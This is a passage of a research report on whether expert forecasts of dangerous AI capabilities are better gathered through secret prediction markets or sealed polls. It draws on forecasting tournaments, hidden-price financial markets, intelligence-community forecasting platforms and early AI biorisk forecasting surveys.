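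Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls beat the markets, especially early in long questions, when the researchers replaced the plain average with a weighted formula. The formula favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and corrected for the average's usual over- or under-confidence. Some of the researchers, writing in Scientific American, put the reduction in error at 10% to 20%. The analysis left out the project's superforecasters, so the result doesn't depend on them, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

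Supporters of polls often cite this result, but it doesn't show that people forecast better when they can't see what others think, because the winning teams could see quite a lot of each other's views. The researchers also ranked people by earnings in the markets and by Brier score in the polls, and they applied a formula based on people's track records only to the polls. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better forecasters chose the polls, but it can't separate the effects of teamwork, scoring and the formula, because they all changed together.

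### Asking traders what they believe

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed some of these differences by polling traders as they traded. In the tournament's third year, 535 traders had to state the probability they believed, from 0 to 100, every time they placed an order. The prices and the poll responses therefore came from the same people with the same information, including the last price and the six best offers on each side.

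The researchers then combined the stated beliefs in several steps, using settings they had chosen from an earlier year's data. Halving the paper's scores, which run from 0 to 2, gives these Brier scores for 113 questions:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Using only the most recent fifth of them | 0.125 |
| Also giving more weight to accurate forecasters | 0.109 |
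| Also extremizing | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the full poll | 0.105 |

The full poll's lead over the market could be luck, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But averaging the poll with the price reliably improved on the price alone, so the traders' stated beliefs contained information that their trades had not added to the price.

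Most of the improvement over the plain average came from dropping old forecasts and favouring people with good records. A sponsor that runs a sealed poll can do both if it asks for regular updates and includes questions that settle soon enough to build a record. The experiment is a poor guide to how much extremizing would help in a sealed poll, because these traders had already seen the price, so their beliefs probably overlapped more than those of experts who had not seen it.

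The poll was more accurate than the market in the first half of each question's life (0.116 against 0.136, where lower is better) and slightly less accurate in the second half (0.096 against 0.093). The poll also did better when there was a large gap between buyers' and sellers' offers, which is common in markets with few traders. Questions about dangerous capabilities may stay open for years with only a few dozen participants, so these findings favour asking for beliefs directly. Dana and colleagues could not tell why the market was slow. They suspected that some traders couldn't find anyone to trade with, but adding the beliefs attached to unfilled orders didn't improve the poll.

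The traders had little money at stake. They received a $250 gift card for taking part in at least 25 questions, and otherwise competed for a place on a leaderboard and the chance to join the superforecasters. They also had no reason to lie about their beliefs, though an employee with a secret to protect might have one.

### Which experiments isolate the hidden price

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of secrecy, which requires changing what people see while keeping the payment and the method of combining answers the same.

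| Comparison | What one group couldn't see | Did payment or the method of combining answers also change? | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da and Huang | Other users' forecasts and their average | No | Hidden, slightly |
| *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* | The crowd's cumulative answer | No | Hidden |
| Bloomfield and O'Hara | Completed trades | No | Visible |
| Palan and colleagues | The price during trading | Yes, the auction rules | Visible |
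| Healy and colleagues, poll against double auction | Nothing, since both groups saw an aggregate | Yes, both | Poll, on the complex task |
| *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, team polls against markets | The market's prices, though teammates shared forecasts | Yes, both | Team polls |
| Dana and colleagues | Nothing, since everyone saw the price | Yes, the method of combining | About equal |

In the cleanest comparisons, hiding the aggregate helped when it was an average or majority of everyone's answers, but hiding trades hurt when the forecast was a market price. This makes sense because an average counts copied information again each time someone repeats it, while traders need to see one another's actions to correct a price. A sponsor that wants secrecy would therefore do better to run a poll than a market with a hidden price.

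None of these experiments tested a continuous market in which only the sponsor sees the price and traders learn nothing about it until the question closes. Palan's sealed auction comes closest, but its traders learned the result within minutes.

Students in a laboratory are also an imperfect guide to how a panel of specialists would behave. The students had no reputations to protect, hardly knew one another, and worked on problems with definite answers, which they learned the same day. Specialists may be better at judging how strong their evidence is, but they are also more likely to know their colleagues' opinions. Hiding the aggregate forecast won't make their judgments independent if they have already discussed the question with each other.

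How long the questions stay open is probably a greater difference. All the information is available at the start of a round that lasts a few minutes, but over a year news arrives at different times. When prices are visible, everyone can infer from a sudden move that somebody has learned something. Experts in a sealed poll would miss that signal and might leave an old forecast unchanged. The Good Judgment questions in Dana's study are a better guide here because they stayed open for 102 days on average, but nobody in that study forecast without seeing a price. The laboratory tasks also seldom involved events as unlikely as 5%, where a small error in the forecast can double the estimated risk.

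A better experiment would randomly divide one panel of experts into two groups, pay both groups and combine their forecasts in the same way, and show the aggregate to only one group. In Dana's study, the gap between the poll's score and the market's was about 8% of the market's score. If results varied as much from question to question as they did in that study, the experiment would need about 400 settled questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual significance level. A sponsor could reach that number with short-term questions about published AI test results, but not with questions about dangerous capabilities alone.

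## What happened when financial markets delayed their prices

Financial markets have changed what traders can see while thousands of professionals traded with real money, conditions that no laboratory can match. The London Stock Exchange let dealers report large trades late. The association that regulates American securities dealers began publishing previously private bond trades. Many investors now trade shares in dark pools, which hide their orders. Nobody made these changes to keep a forecast secret, so most studies of them measure the cost of trading, and only a few test whether prices became less accurate.

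### Hiding offers and hiding completed trades

A market can hide current offers, completed trades, or both. *Dark trading and price discovery* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2015) explains why hiding offers matters. When an investor offers on an open exchange to buy 10,000 shares at $50, everyone gets a hint about what the shares are worth, even if nobody sells to her. In a dark pool, others learn of her offer only if it leads to a trade. Even then, they don't learn when she made it, whether she first wanted more shares, or, in many cases, whether the buyer or the seller started the trade.

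| Market | Can traders see current offers? | Can they see completed trades? |
|---|---|---|
| London, large trades | Yes | After a delay |
| US corporate bonds before July 2002 | No | No |
| US corporate bonds after publication | No | Yes |
| Dark pools | No, but a nearby exchange shows its own | Yes |
| A market only the sponsor can read | No | No |

With Hanson's market maker, a sponsor can't hide completed trades and still show the current price, because that price reveals the net total of all trades so far.

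### Late reports of large trades in London

Until 1997, investors in London bought and sold shares by telephoning a dealer. Dealers had to display prices on a shared screen and honor them for trades up to a "normal market size" of about 2.5% of an average day's trading. A dealer who bought a much larger block from a pension fund then had to find other buyers for it. Dealers argued that if rivals heard about the purchase at once, the rivals would lower their prices before the dealer could resell, so he would have to pay the fund less to cover that risk.

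According to The Independent's *View from City Road*, dealers had to disclose every trade immediately until 1989, when the exchange gave them 24 hours to disclose trades above £100,000. Two years later it cut the delay to 90 minutes, for trades of more than three times the normal size. It later allowed five days for the very largest trades.

Gemmill (1996), in *Transparency and liquidity*, compared 5,987 large trades made under three publication rules. They required trades to be published immediately in 1987–88, within 24 hours in 1989–90 and within 90 minutes in 1991–92. If the dealers were right, the spread between their buying and selling prices should have been narrowest when they had 24 hours. Spreads differed from year to year, but they followed market volatility more closely than the publication rule. Gemmill concluded that delay did not make trading cheaper or easier, and he told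 The Independent that its only benefit was to the profits of the firms that used it.

He also found that prices reached their new level quickly under all three rules. This is reassuring for a sponsor worried about accuracy but not for one worried about secrecy, because prices reflected the information before the exchange published the trade. Dealers who knew about a large trade could change the prices they displayed, and anyone they approached as a possible buyer could guess the reason for the call.

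Later studies of London found that the delays made little difference to trading costs. In January 1996 the exchange limited delays to 60 minutes and allowed them only for customer trades of more than six times the normal size. *Price formation and transparency on the London Stock Exchange* (Saporta, Trebeschi and Vila, 1999) found no sign that the new limits widened spreads in seven companies' shares. *The Proof of the Pudding* (Board and Sutcliffe, 2000) reached the same conclusion from 60 companies. But this was a weak test of secrecy, because Board and Sutcliffe had earlier found that dealers didn't make full use of the delay to resell what they had bought.

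### Evidence that delay keeps informed traders in the market

Newer research on futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, complicates Gemmill's result. He measured price movements around the time of each trade. *Off-market block trades* (2021) also measured them when the trade was made public, and found that prices moved again. Some of the information had therefore stayed secret until then, and prices had been slightly wrong in the meantime.

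That would be a simple drawback of delay if the same people traded either way. Frino, Galati and Gerace (2022), in *Reporting delays and the information content of off‐market trades*, tested whether they do. Traders in futures on the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, could delay reporting privately negotiated trades of at least 500 contracts by up to an hour. On 19 February 2018, the exchange raised that minimum to 3,328 contracts. If well-informed traders valued the delay, trades between the two sizes should have carried less information after the change.

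In a 2021 draft, Frino, Galati and Gerace report that the lasting price effect of trades fell clearly when they lost their reporting delay, but did not change for the larger trades that kept it. They infer that immediate reporting drove some informed traders away. A delay may therefore slow the release of information while increasing the amount that eventually reaches the price.

The effect is small, since prices moved by at most about 0.06% on average around these trades. The comparison is imperfect. Fewer than 300 of the final study's 3,466 trades were large enough to keep the delay, and trades that large may attract a different kind of trader. New European trading rules had also taken effect only weeks earlier.

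### Publishing bond trades in the United States

American corporate bond prices were much more secret to begin with. Before July 2002, an investor selling a bond could not look up current offers or recent trades, so she had little way of knowing whether a dealer's price was fair. The regulator then required dealers to report every trade to a system called TRACE. At first the regulator published trades only for the safest and largest bond issues, because some dealers and officials feared that publishing trades in other bonds would make dealers stop trading them.

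To test that fear, the regulator asked three economists, Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri, to design an experiment, which they describe in *Transparency and Liquidity* (2006). They formed 90 pairs of medium-grade bonds, matched by industry, age, time to repayment and how often they traded. They chose one bond from each pair at random, and from 14 April 2003 the regulator published its trades while keeping the other's private. The regulator also began publishing trades in 30 rarely traded bonds.

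Trading costs were high to begin with, especially for small investors. On trades of up to ten bonds, the spread averaged $2.35 per $100 of face value, so someone who bought and then sold $10,000 of bonds lost about $235. Spreads fell for both groups during the experiment, but fell further for the published bonds at every trade size except the largest. For trades of 101 to 250 bonds, the extra fall was 22 or 38 cents per $100, depending on how it was measured. Goldstein and colleagues think investors used the published prices to bargain with dealers. Publication didn't increase trading, and it had no detectable effect on costs for the 30 rarely traded bonds.

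*Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2005) compared institutions' trades before and after TRACE began and estimated a much larger effect. Trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose trades became public and by about 20% for bonds whose trades stayed private. Investors can use one bond's published price to judge a similar bond, which could explain the 20% fall. If so, the unpublished bonds in the 2003 experiment probably benefited too, and the experiment understated the effect of publication. The experiment is still the more convincing of the two studies because it assigned bonds at random, while many changes besides TRACE could have affected the before-and-after comparison.

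Dealers reacted in some of the ways critics had feared. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* reports that the cost of trading fell, but so did the quality and quantity of dealers' services.

Cheaper trading can also make prices more accurate, since high trading costs, like the fees discussed earlier, discourage people from correcting small errors. More direct evidence comes from a study of investment funds by Gjergji Cici, Scott Gibson and John Merrick, summarised in FINRA's *TRACE Independent Academic Studies*. Funds must value their bonds every month, and they often valued the same bond differently. As TRACE expanded, their valuations became more precise. But funds that all copy the last published price will agree even if that price is wrong.

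### Trading in the dark beside an open exchange

A typical dark pool matches its customers at the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers on an open exchange, instead of setting its own prices. The worry is that if enough trading moves to dark pools, the exchange's prices will reflect less of what traders know.

Zhu (2014), in *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?*, showed that the opposite can happen. Suppose the exchange will buy a share from investors at $49 and sell it to them at $51, so the dark pool trades at $50. In the pool, 100 ordinary investors want to buy and 100 want to sell, for reasons unrelated to the share's value. Then 50 informed traders, who have heard good news, also try to buy. With 150 buyers for 100 sellers, each buyer has a two-in-three chance of getting a share. Every seller finds a buyer, and half the ordinary investors are selling, so their average chance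 of trading is five in six.

Informed traders therefore have more reason to pay the extra dollar for a guaranteed trade on the exchange, where their buying moves the price. As ordinary investors leave for the dark pool, the exchange's prices contain less noise. Its spreads also widen, because dealers are more likely to face better-informed traders. Zhu adds that the longer private information stays valuable, the less a dark pool helps.

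The result depends on who the informed traders are. Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Strategic Informed Trading and Dark Pools*, modelled a single large trader with private information. Such a trader trades more in the dark pool when the information is more valuable, so the public price is least informative when the information is most valuable. Ye and Zhu found support for this in trades by activist investors. An employee who has seen an unreleased AI model succeed is more like this single trader than like Zhu's many traders with the same news.

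Comerton-Forde and Putniņš studied trading in the shares of 500 large Australian companies between 2008 and 2011. As Zhu predicted, dark trades carried less information than trades on the exchange, and spreads on the exchange widened as dark trading grew. They judged the accuracy of prices by testing whether past price movements predicted later ones, which they shouldn't if prices already reflect what traders know. Low levels of dark trading didn't make prices less accurate and may have made them more accurate, but accuracy began to fall once dark trading exceeded about 10% of the value traded in a share.

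Raising the share of dark trading from 10% to 20% made prices more predictable by 10% to 15% of a standard deviation. The increase was 19% to 26% in a version of the analysis meant to rule out that bad prices had caused traders to move to dark trading. Very large trades that brokers negotiated privately did no harm, even at about 40% of all trading. Brokers could find buyers who had never placed an order and assure them that the seller was selling only to raise cash.

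Comerton-Forde and Putniņš suggest that ordinary dark trading may do harm by discouraging research. Traders have less reason to pay for information when fewer ordinary investors are left on the exchange to profit from, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. This matters most when each trader would have discovered something different, because the price can still reflect a fact they would all have found even if some of them stop looking.

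How a dark venue sets prices may matter more than what it hides. Foley and Putniņš (2015), in *Should we be afraid of the dark?*, studied new limits on dark trading in Canada. They found that dark venues where traders name their own prices made market prices more accurate and trading cheaper, while those that copied the exchange's midpoint brought no benefit. The first kind is closer to a hidden prediction market, but its traders could still look at an open exchange before naming a price.

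### Few informed traders in a small market

In *How Dark Trading Harms Financial Markets?*, Halim, Riyanto and colleagues tested dark trading in groups closer in size to an expert panel. They recruited 192 students in Singapore and divided them into markets of 12. Half the markets had only an open exchange, and the others also had a dark pool that priced trades at the exchange's midpoint. In some markets three of the 12 traders knew which of two possible states determined the asset's value, and in others nine did.

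With three informed traders, adding the dark pool made prices less accurate. The typical gap between the market price and the correct one grew by 12% of the correct price, or by 6% after the researchers adjusted for participants' age, attitude to risk and other characteristics. With nine informed traders, the dark pool had no significant effect on accuracy. Total trading didn't change in either case, but much of it moved off the exchange. When only three people know the answer, everyone else has to learn it by watching their orders, so they lose more information with each order that is hidden.

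Contrary to Zhu's prediction, informed traders also found the dark pool more attractive than uninformed traders did. In the group's earlier experiment, the best-informed traders had tended to favor the open venue. Informed people's choice of venue evidently depends on the details, so a sponsor can't count on them to choose the open one.

### What carries over to a panel of experts

London's shares were heavily traded throughout the delay, with professional dealers and prices on a screen. A panel on dangerous AI capabilities would have perhaps thirty members, few trades and no outside price to consult. London's results therefore can't show that experts would forecast well without seeing a price. They do support a narrower arrangement, in which members all see the price as they trade and the public sees it later, because the people who corrected London's prices could also see prices as they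 traded.

The same evidence gives less reason to expect that the forecast would stay secret. In London, information leaked through the prices that dealers displayed. A closed panel wouldn't have displayed prices, but its members could still trade elsewhere on what they had seen.

The 10% threshold for dark trading doesn't apply to a market whose prices only the sponsor can read. The threshold describes how much trading can leave an open exchange before that exchange's prices get worse, and the secret market has no open exchange beside it. If all trading moved to a dark pool, the pool would have no exchange midpoint to copy. The savings from publishing bond trades don't carry over either, because they seem to have come from bargaining with dealers, and traders can't bargain with an automated market maker.

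The 30 rarely traded bonds look more like a forecasting panel. They changed hands less than once every two days, and publishing their trades made no measurable difference to the cost of trading. This doesn't show that hiding trades is harmless in a quiet market, because the study didn't measure the accuracy of prices and, with so few trades, could have missed a moderate effect on costs.

The Singapore result applies best to an expert panel, because those markets had only 12 traders and no professional dealers. It suggests that hiding orders does the most damage when a few people hold most of the information, as would happen on a panel with two or three members from leading AI companies. The size of the loss is much harder to apply to such a panel, because the students could still watch an open exchange and the informed traders among them knew the answer for certain.

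Even a small loss of accuracy would matter more to a prediction market's sponsor than to a stock exchange. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, point out that stock markets also raise money for companies and hold people's savings, while prediction markets mainly produce the information in their prices. A stock exchange might reasonably accept slightly less accurate prices in return for easier trading, but a sponsor is paying only for that information.

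Delaying prices would probably also attract informed traders to a market on AI capabilities, since an expert who can trade before others copy her has more to gain from what she knows. An hour was enough for the futures traders, but someone who knows what an unreleased model can do may keep that advantage for months. A delay of an hour, or even London's five days, would protect very little of it.

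## Forecasting platforms inside governments

The US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market out of public view for about ten years. Its members, several thousand people with top-secret clearance, could all see the prices. Its record therefore shows what can happen when a market excludes the public, but not how well people forecast when they can't see the prices.

### From public betting to a classified network

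In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was about to open the Policy Analysis Market, where members of the public could have traded on political and military events in the Middle East. Two senators attacked it as a way to profit from terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) attributes the closure to controversy over betting on national security. Critics objected mainly to people making money from deaths, and much less to enemies reading the prices, so the closure is weak evidence of how dangerous open prices would have been.

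The Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened in 2010, avoided this objection by using points instead of money. IARPA, the agency that later sponsored the Good Judgment Project, launched it with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could join. By January 2018, about 4,300 people had made about 190,000 forecasts, an average of 44 each, but only several hundred took part regularly.

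Most of the market's questions were less secret than its prices. The administrators usually settled them from news reports by the BBC, Reuters or The Economist, though they could also use classified reports. Many of the same questions went to the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, who had no clearance. The market therefore gives little guidance on questions too sensitive to show to outsiders.

### The market against intelligence reports

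Intelligence reports have traditionally expressed forecasts in words, such as "likely" or "we cannot rule out". Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had to turn these words into numbers to compare the forecasts with the market's. They chose 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014 and posted them on the market as questions. In an invented example, a warning of "widespread internal violence" becomes a question about whether clashes between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week. They left 28 of the questions vague to stay closer to the reports' language.

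Five experienced analysts who hadn't written the reports then worked through the questions, though none of them did all 99. For each question, a reader gave her own probability, read the report, and estimated the probability it implied. She then made a second estimate that allowed for events since its publication. Stastny and Lehner compared these figures with the market price on the day she submitted them:

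| Forecast | Average distance from what happened |
|---|---|
| Market price | 30.2 points |
| Reader's own forecast, before reading the report | 37.1 points |
| Reader's interpretation of the report, allowing for later events | 39.4 points |
| Reader's interpretation of the report | 41.6 points |

The market had newer information, because its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. This doesn't seem to explain its lead, which was smaller after the longest delays. The market also kept most of its lead when readers allowed for later events.

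A more serious problem is that the readers' interpretations may not have measured the reports' forecasts. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their interpretations of the same report differed by 50 points or more. Mandel (2019) argued in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* that readers couldn't put aside the opinions they had just written down. Their interpretations correlated at 0.52 with their own forecasts, and the readers whose own forecasts were most accurate also seemed to find the most accurate forecasts in the reports. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 for the best reader to 0.362 for the worst, so the reports would have looked much better or worse with different readers.

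Mandel also found no significant difference between the market's Brier scores and those of the readers' own forecasts, which they made alone and without seeing the price. After reading the reports, the readers scored marginally better than the market.

The table seems to contradict this, since the market's forecasts were about seven points closer to the truth than the readers', perhaps because measuring average distance rewards overconfidence. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, an honest forecast of 70% is 42 points from the outcome on average, while a forecast of 100% is only 30 points away. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favours the honest forecast, at 0.21 against 0.30. Stastny and Lehner found that the market beat the interpreted reports on both measures, but its advantage over a good analyst working alone is doubtful.

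Both the market and the reports overestimated the chance that events would happen. Only four of the 15 events that the market put at 60% to 80% occurred, as did four of the 35 that it put at 20% to 40%. Stastny and Lehner had no obvious explanation, though they suspected that the questions were unusually hard. A sponsor that acted on such prices would respond to many false alarms. It could correct for the bias only if it had enough settled questions to measure it.

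The reports were still useful for their reasoning. In 37 cases, a reader moved her forecast away from the figure she thought the report implied. One reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and lowered her forecast to 25%. The change made the forecast more accurate in 32 of the 37 cases. These cases are a small part of the data, but they suggest that a sponsor should collect experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

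The comparison also can't show why a market would do better. Traders chose which questions to answer and when, and later learned whether they had been right. Report writers usually had their subjects chosen for them and faced more criticism if they were wrong. Mandel recommended giving the same questions to the market and to small teams of analysts, which would remove some of these differences. Agencies would have to run such a trial themselves, because outside researchers can't recruit the analysts.

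### The market against people without secret information

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, used to claim that the project's elite forecasters, called superforecasters, were more than 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The claim appears in its *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), but the study behind it did not compare superforecasters with analysts. If superforecasters did have that advantage, a sponsor might not need experts with secret knowledge.

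Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, led that study, *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market* (2015). It compared the classified market with the project's polls on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, the polls were 34.7% more accurate. On the Brier scale, that would be the difference between 0.20 and about 0.13.

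The people in the polls were a mixture of superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, and the project combined their answers with a weighted formula similar to the one described earlier. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb Research, the weights reflected people's expertise and psychological traits as well as their records. The analysts' forecast was simply the market price, without a formula like this. The 34.7% therefore reflects the better way of combining answers as well as any difference between the two groups.

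The project also ran a prediction market for its volunteers, which allows a better comparison between them and the analysts. According to the Arb Research review, the volunteers' market did about as well as the classified one, so access to secrets seems to have given the analysts little or no advantage on these questions. That could be because secrets seldom settle questions about elections or border disputes, or because the analysts had jobs to do and put less effort into trading.

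The 30% figure also predates the study's results. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler trace it to a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, who wrote that the top forecasters had beaten analysts by about that much. At the time, fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed. Another version, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, makes the right comparison, between the project and the classified market, and puts the project's lead at 25% or 30%.

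Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that their company's website had used imprecise language, and that no data exist on whether any superforecaster beat any analyst. They argue indirectly instead, from the fact that superforecasters trading in their own market the following year were about as accurate as the formula that had beaten the analysts. But the questions that year were different, and the company sells superforecasters' predictions.

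The result is encouraging for sponsors that want forecasts on matters of public record, because they could ask outsiders and keep only the combined answer secret. It is much less relevant to forecasting what an unreleased AI model can do. Volunteers can learn a lot about a foreign election from newspapers, but the developer may not have published anything about the model.

### Why officials ignored the forecasts

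Few people in government used the market's forecasts, even though thousands could see them. One former insider guessed that intelligence analysts had cited them in only 10 to 20 finished reports in the market's history, or about two a year. This estimate comes from *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), which is based on interviews with 25 national security professionals.

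The market also lacked an owner. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, agreed to run it but then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside its job of researching new methods. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' explanations into five categories, and an interviewee could give more than one. The most common, given by 60%, was bureaucratic politics. Analysts gained nothing professionally by using the market, and some may have feared it because it gave junior and senior analysts' forecasts equal weight and kept a record of who had been wrong. Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities was cited by 56%, and one interviewee argued that most major decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Finally, 48% said that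 people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were, and one analyst had assumed that the traders were colleagues with too little to do.

Only 8% blamed the difficulty of using the market, and the same share blamed distrust of its methods. Better software probably would not have saved the market, then. Many interviewees thought it needed a senior official who would ask to see the forecasts, because that would give analysts a reason to include them.

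Samotin and colleagues found their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and personal contacts, so the interviewees already knew about the market. Analysts who had never heard of it might have given different reasons. The differences between the three leading explanations are also too small to rank them reliably.

Secrecy probably made the problem worse, because outsiders couldn't press officials to act on the forecasts and newspapers couldn't report that the market had been right. The researchers did not include secrecy among the five explanations they tested. A price shown only to the sponsor would have even fewer readers. Before paying for a secret forecast, a sponsor should decide which official will read it, how often, and what that official will do if the forecast probability doubles.

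Of the 18 interviewees who gave a view, nine wanted future platforms to be unclassified, six wanted classified and unclassified platforms side by side, and three wanted only a classified one. Supporters of unclassified platforms hoped for more participants and a wider range of views, while one supporter of a classified platform feared leaks. All the interviewees were willing to include allied countries, though one thought this would work only on an unclassified system.

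### Why the advice turned from markets to polls

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, studied the classified market's failure and advised the US government to use a prediction poll next time. Its 2021 report, *Keeping Score*, gave several reasons why markets work badly in classified settings. One is that too few people trade on each question. The market had several hundred regular traders, but they could choose among many questions, and an obscure one might attract only a handful. In a poll, each person's answer counts even if nobody else is online that week.

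Another reason is that traders can profit from skill at trading rather than skill at forecasting. Suppose a trader who checks the market every morning notices that a price doesn't yet reflect the overnight news. She buys at 40 points and sells that afternoon at 55, making 15 points per contract without forming any opinion about whether the event will happen. A colleague who correctly puts the chance at 55% but logs in after the price has reached 55 earns nothing. An agency that used their earnings to find its best forecasters would choose the wrong person. One official told Ciocca and colleagues that the classified market had seen "a fair amount of gaming".

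Their 2022 report repeated the advice. It also cited the Good Judgment Project's randomised comparison, in which polls beat markets, although the two differed in several other ways. The report and the paper by Samotin and colleagues share an author, Michael Horowitz, and seem to draw on the same 25 interviews, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent findings.

Britain had already chosen a poll, Cosmic Bazaar, whose website opened in April 2020. Officials used it to give probabilities on subjects such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the extent of Arctic sea ice and the spread of COVID-19. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) lists civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies among the participants. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts,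 and by November 2021 the total had reached 19,000. Participants were anonymous and won no prizes, but the site ranked them by accuracy.

Cosmic Bazaar relied on open sources, which anyone can obtain legally. This made it easier to include the police and foreign allies, who couldn't have used a top-secret network. Secret information could still influence the forecasts, because a spy who has read an intercepted message can't forget it when she estimates a probability. But when hundreds of people answer, one spy's estimate is hard to detect in the average.

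Ciocca and colleagues suggested Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States because so many people across government had joined. But they gave no accuracy scores for it, and the American market had also attracted thousands of people. The number of forecasts doesn't show whether they were accurate or whether ministers read them.

American officials were planning a successor by then. In 2021 a deputy director of national intelligence announced that the National Intelligence Council would try again, and in February 2022 the University of Maryland and the company Cultivate Labs launched INFER-Public, the first of three planned platforms. It was open to researchers, students and other members of the public, and its early questions covered artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. The other two were for civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence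 agencies. The officials whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed gave, on average, a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a forecasting platform within five to ten years, or by about 2032.

### What a compartment does to a members-only price

Agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments, and an official with top-secret clearance can see what is in one only if she also has permission for that programme. A market open to everyone with top-secret clearance therefore includes many people who aren't supposed to know one another's secrets.

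Suppose the market price implies a 20% chance that a country will test a new missile by July. Six analysts on a programme that intercepts the country's messages learn that engineers have begun preparations, and they buy until the price reaches 60%. A colleague outside the programme sees the jump and can find nothing in the news or in her own files to explain it. The odds have risen sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2, so she can infer that somebody has evidence about six times as likely to turn up if a test is coming as if it isn't. If she also knows that only one programme watches that country's missile engineers, she can probably tell where the evidence came from.

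The market let members explain their forecasts to one another, but the six analysts can't give their real reason. If traders usually explain large bets, a large bet without an explanation is a further clue that the reason is in a compartment.

The analysts could protect the secret by not trading, but then the price would stay at 20%. If the real chance is 60%, the expected Brier score would be 0.40, compared with 0.24 at a price of 60%. Everyone else might also trust the 20% too much, because they would assume that traders with top-secret clearance had taken the secret evidence into account. A rule banning people from trading on subjects covered by their compartments would have the same effect, and colleagues might notice which specialists had suddenly stopped trading.

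A separate market for each compartment would keep each compartment's secrets separate but leave very few traders in each. If about one member in ten trades regularly, as on the American market, a programme with 60 staff would have about six regular traders, too few to keep many prices up to date.

A sealed poll handles compartments better, because each analyst can use everything she knows without revealing it to her colleagues. But if 40 analysts without access to the intercepts answer 20% and the six with access answer 60%, a plain average gives 25%, which hides the six analysts' warning. The official who combines the forecasts therefore has to group them by the evidence behind them, as described earlier.

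That official needs permission to see every compartment involved, and anybody she shows the result to may need it too. This limits the readership even more than ordinary secrecy does, and it was already hard to find readers for the American market. She might only be able to tell others to prepare for a test, without giving the probability or the reason.

Confidentiality agreements would create similar compartments on a panel of AI experts. Suppose the panel includes staff from three rival developers, and everyone on it can see the price. One developer's new model succeeds at a dangerous task, its employees raise their forecasts, and the price jumps. Employees of the other two companies then have reason to think that a rival has succeeded and that the task is possible. To prevent this leak, the first company would probably forbid its staff to trade on what they had seen, and the sponsor would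 lose the information it had recruited them to provide. With a sealed poll, the company would have to trust only the sponsor to protect its results.

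## Expert forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities so far

Most of what we know about how experts forecast dangerous AI capabilities comes from surveys, in which participants state probabilities and the organisers publish a summary, with no trading. Two of these surveys can now be checked against what happened. In one, experts overestimated by years how long AI would take to pass a test, and in the other they greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

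### A test that AI passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies expert prediction, ran both surveys. For the earlier one, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. Participants then considered thirteen scenarios about what AI might be able to do. For the scenario in which AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%.

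Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. A second capability on the list had probably arrived too, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The two risk figures imply that experts thought an early pass unlikely. The 1.5% applied if AI reached the level by early 2026. Suppose one forecaster gave both medians as her own answers. Her 0.3% must then be an average of 1.5% if AI passes in time and some lower figure if it doesn't, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Even if the lower figure were zero, she could give AI at most a 20% chance of passing in time. On learning that o3 had passed, she should have raised her forecast to 1.5%.

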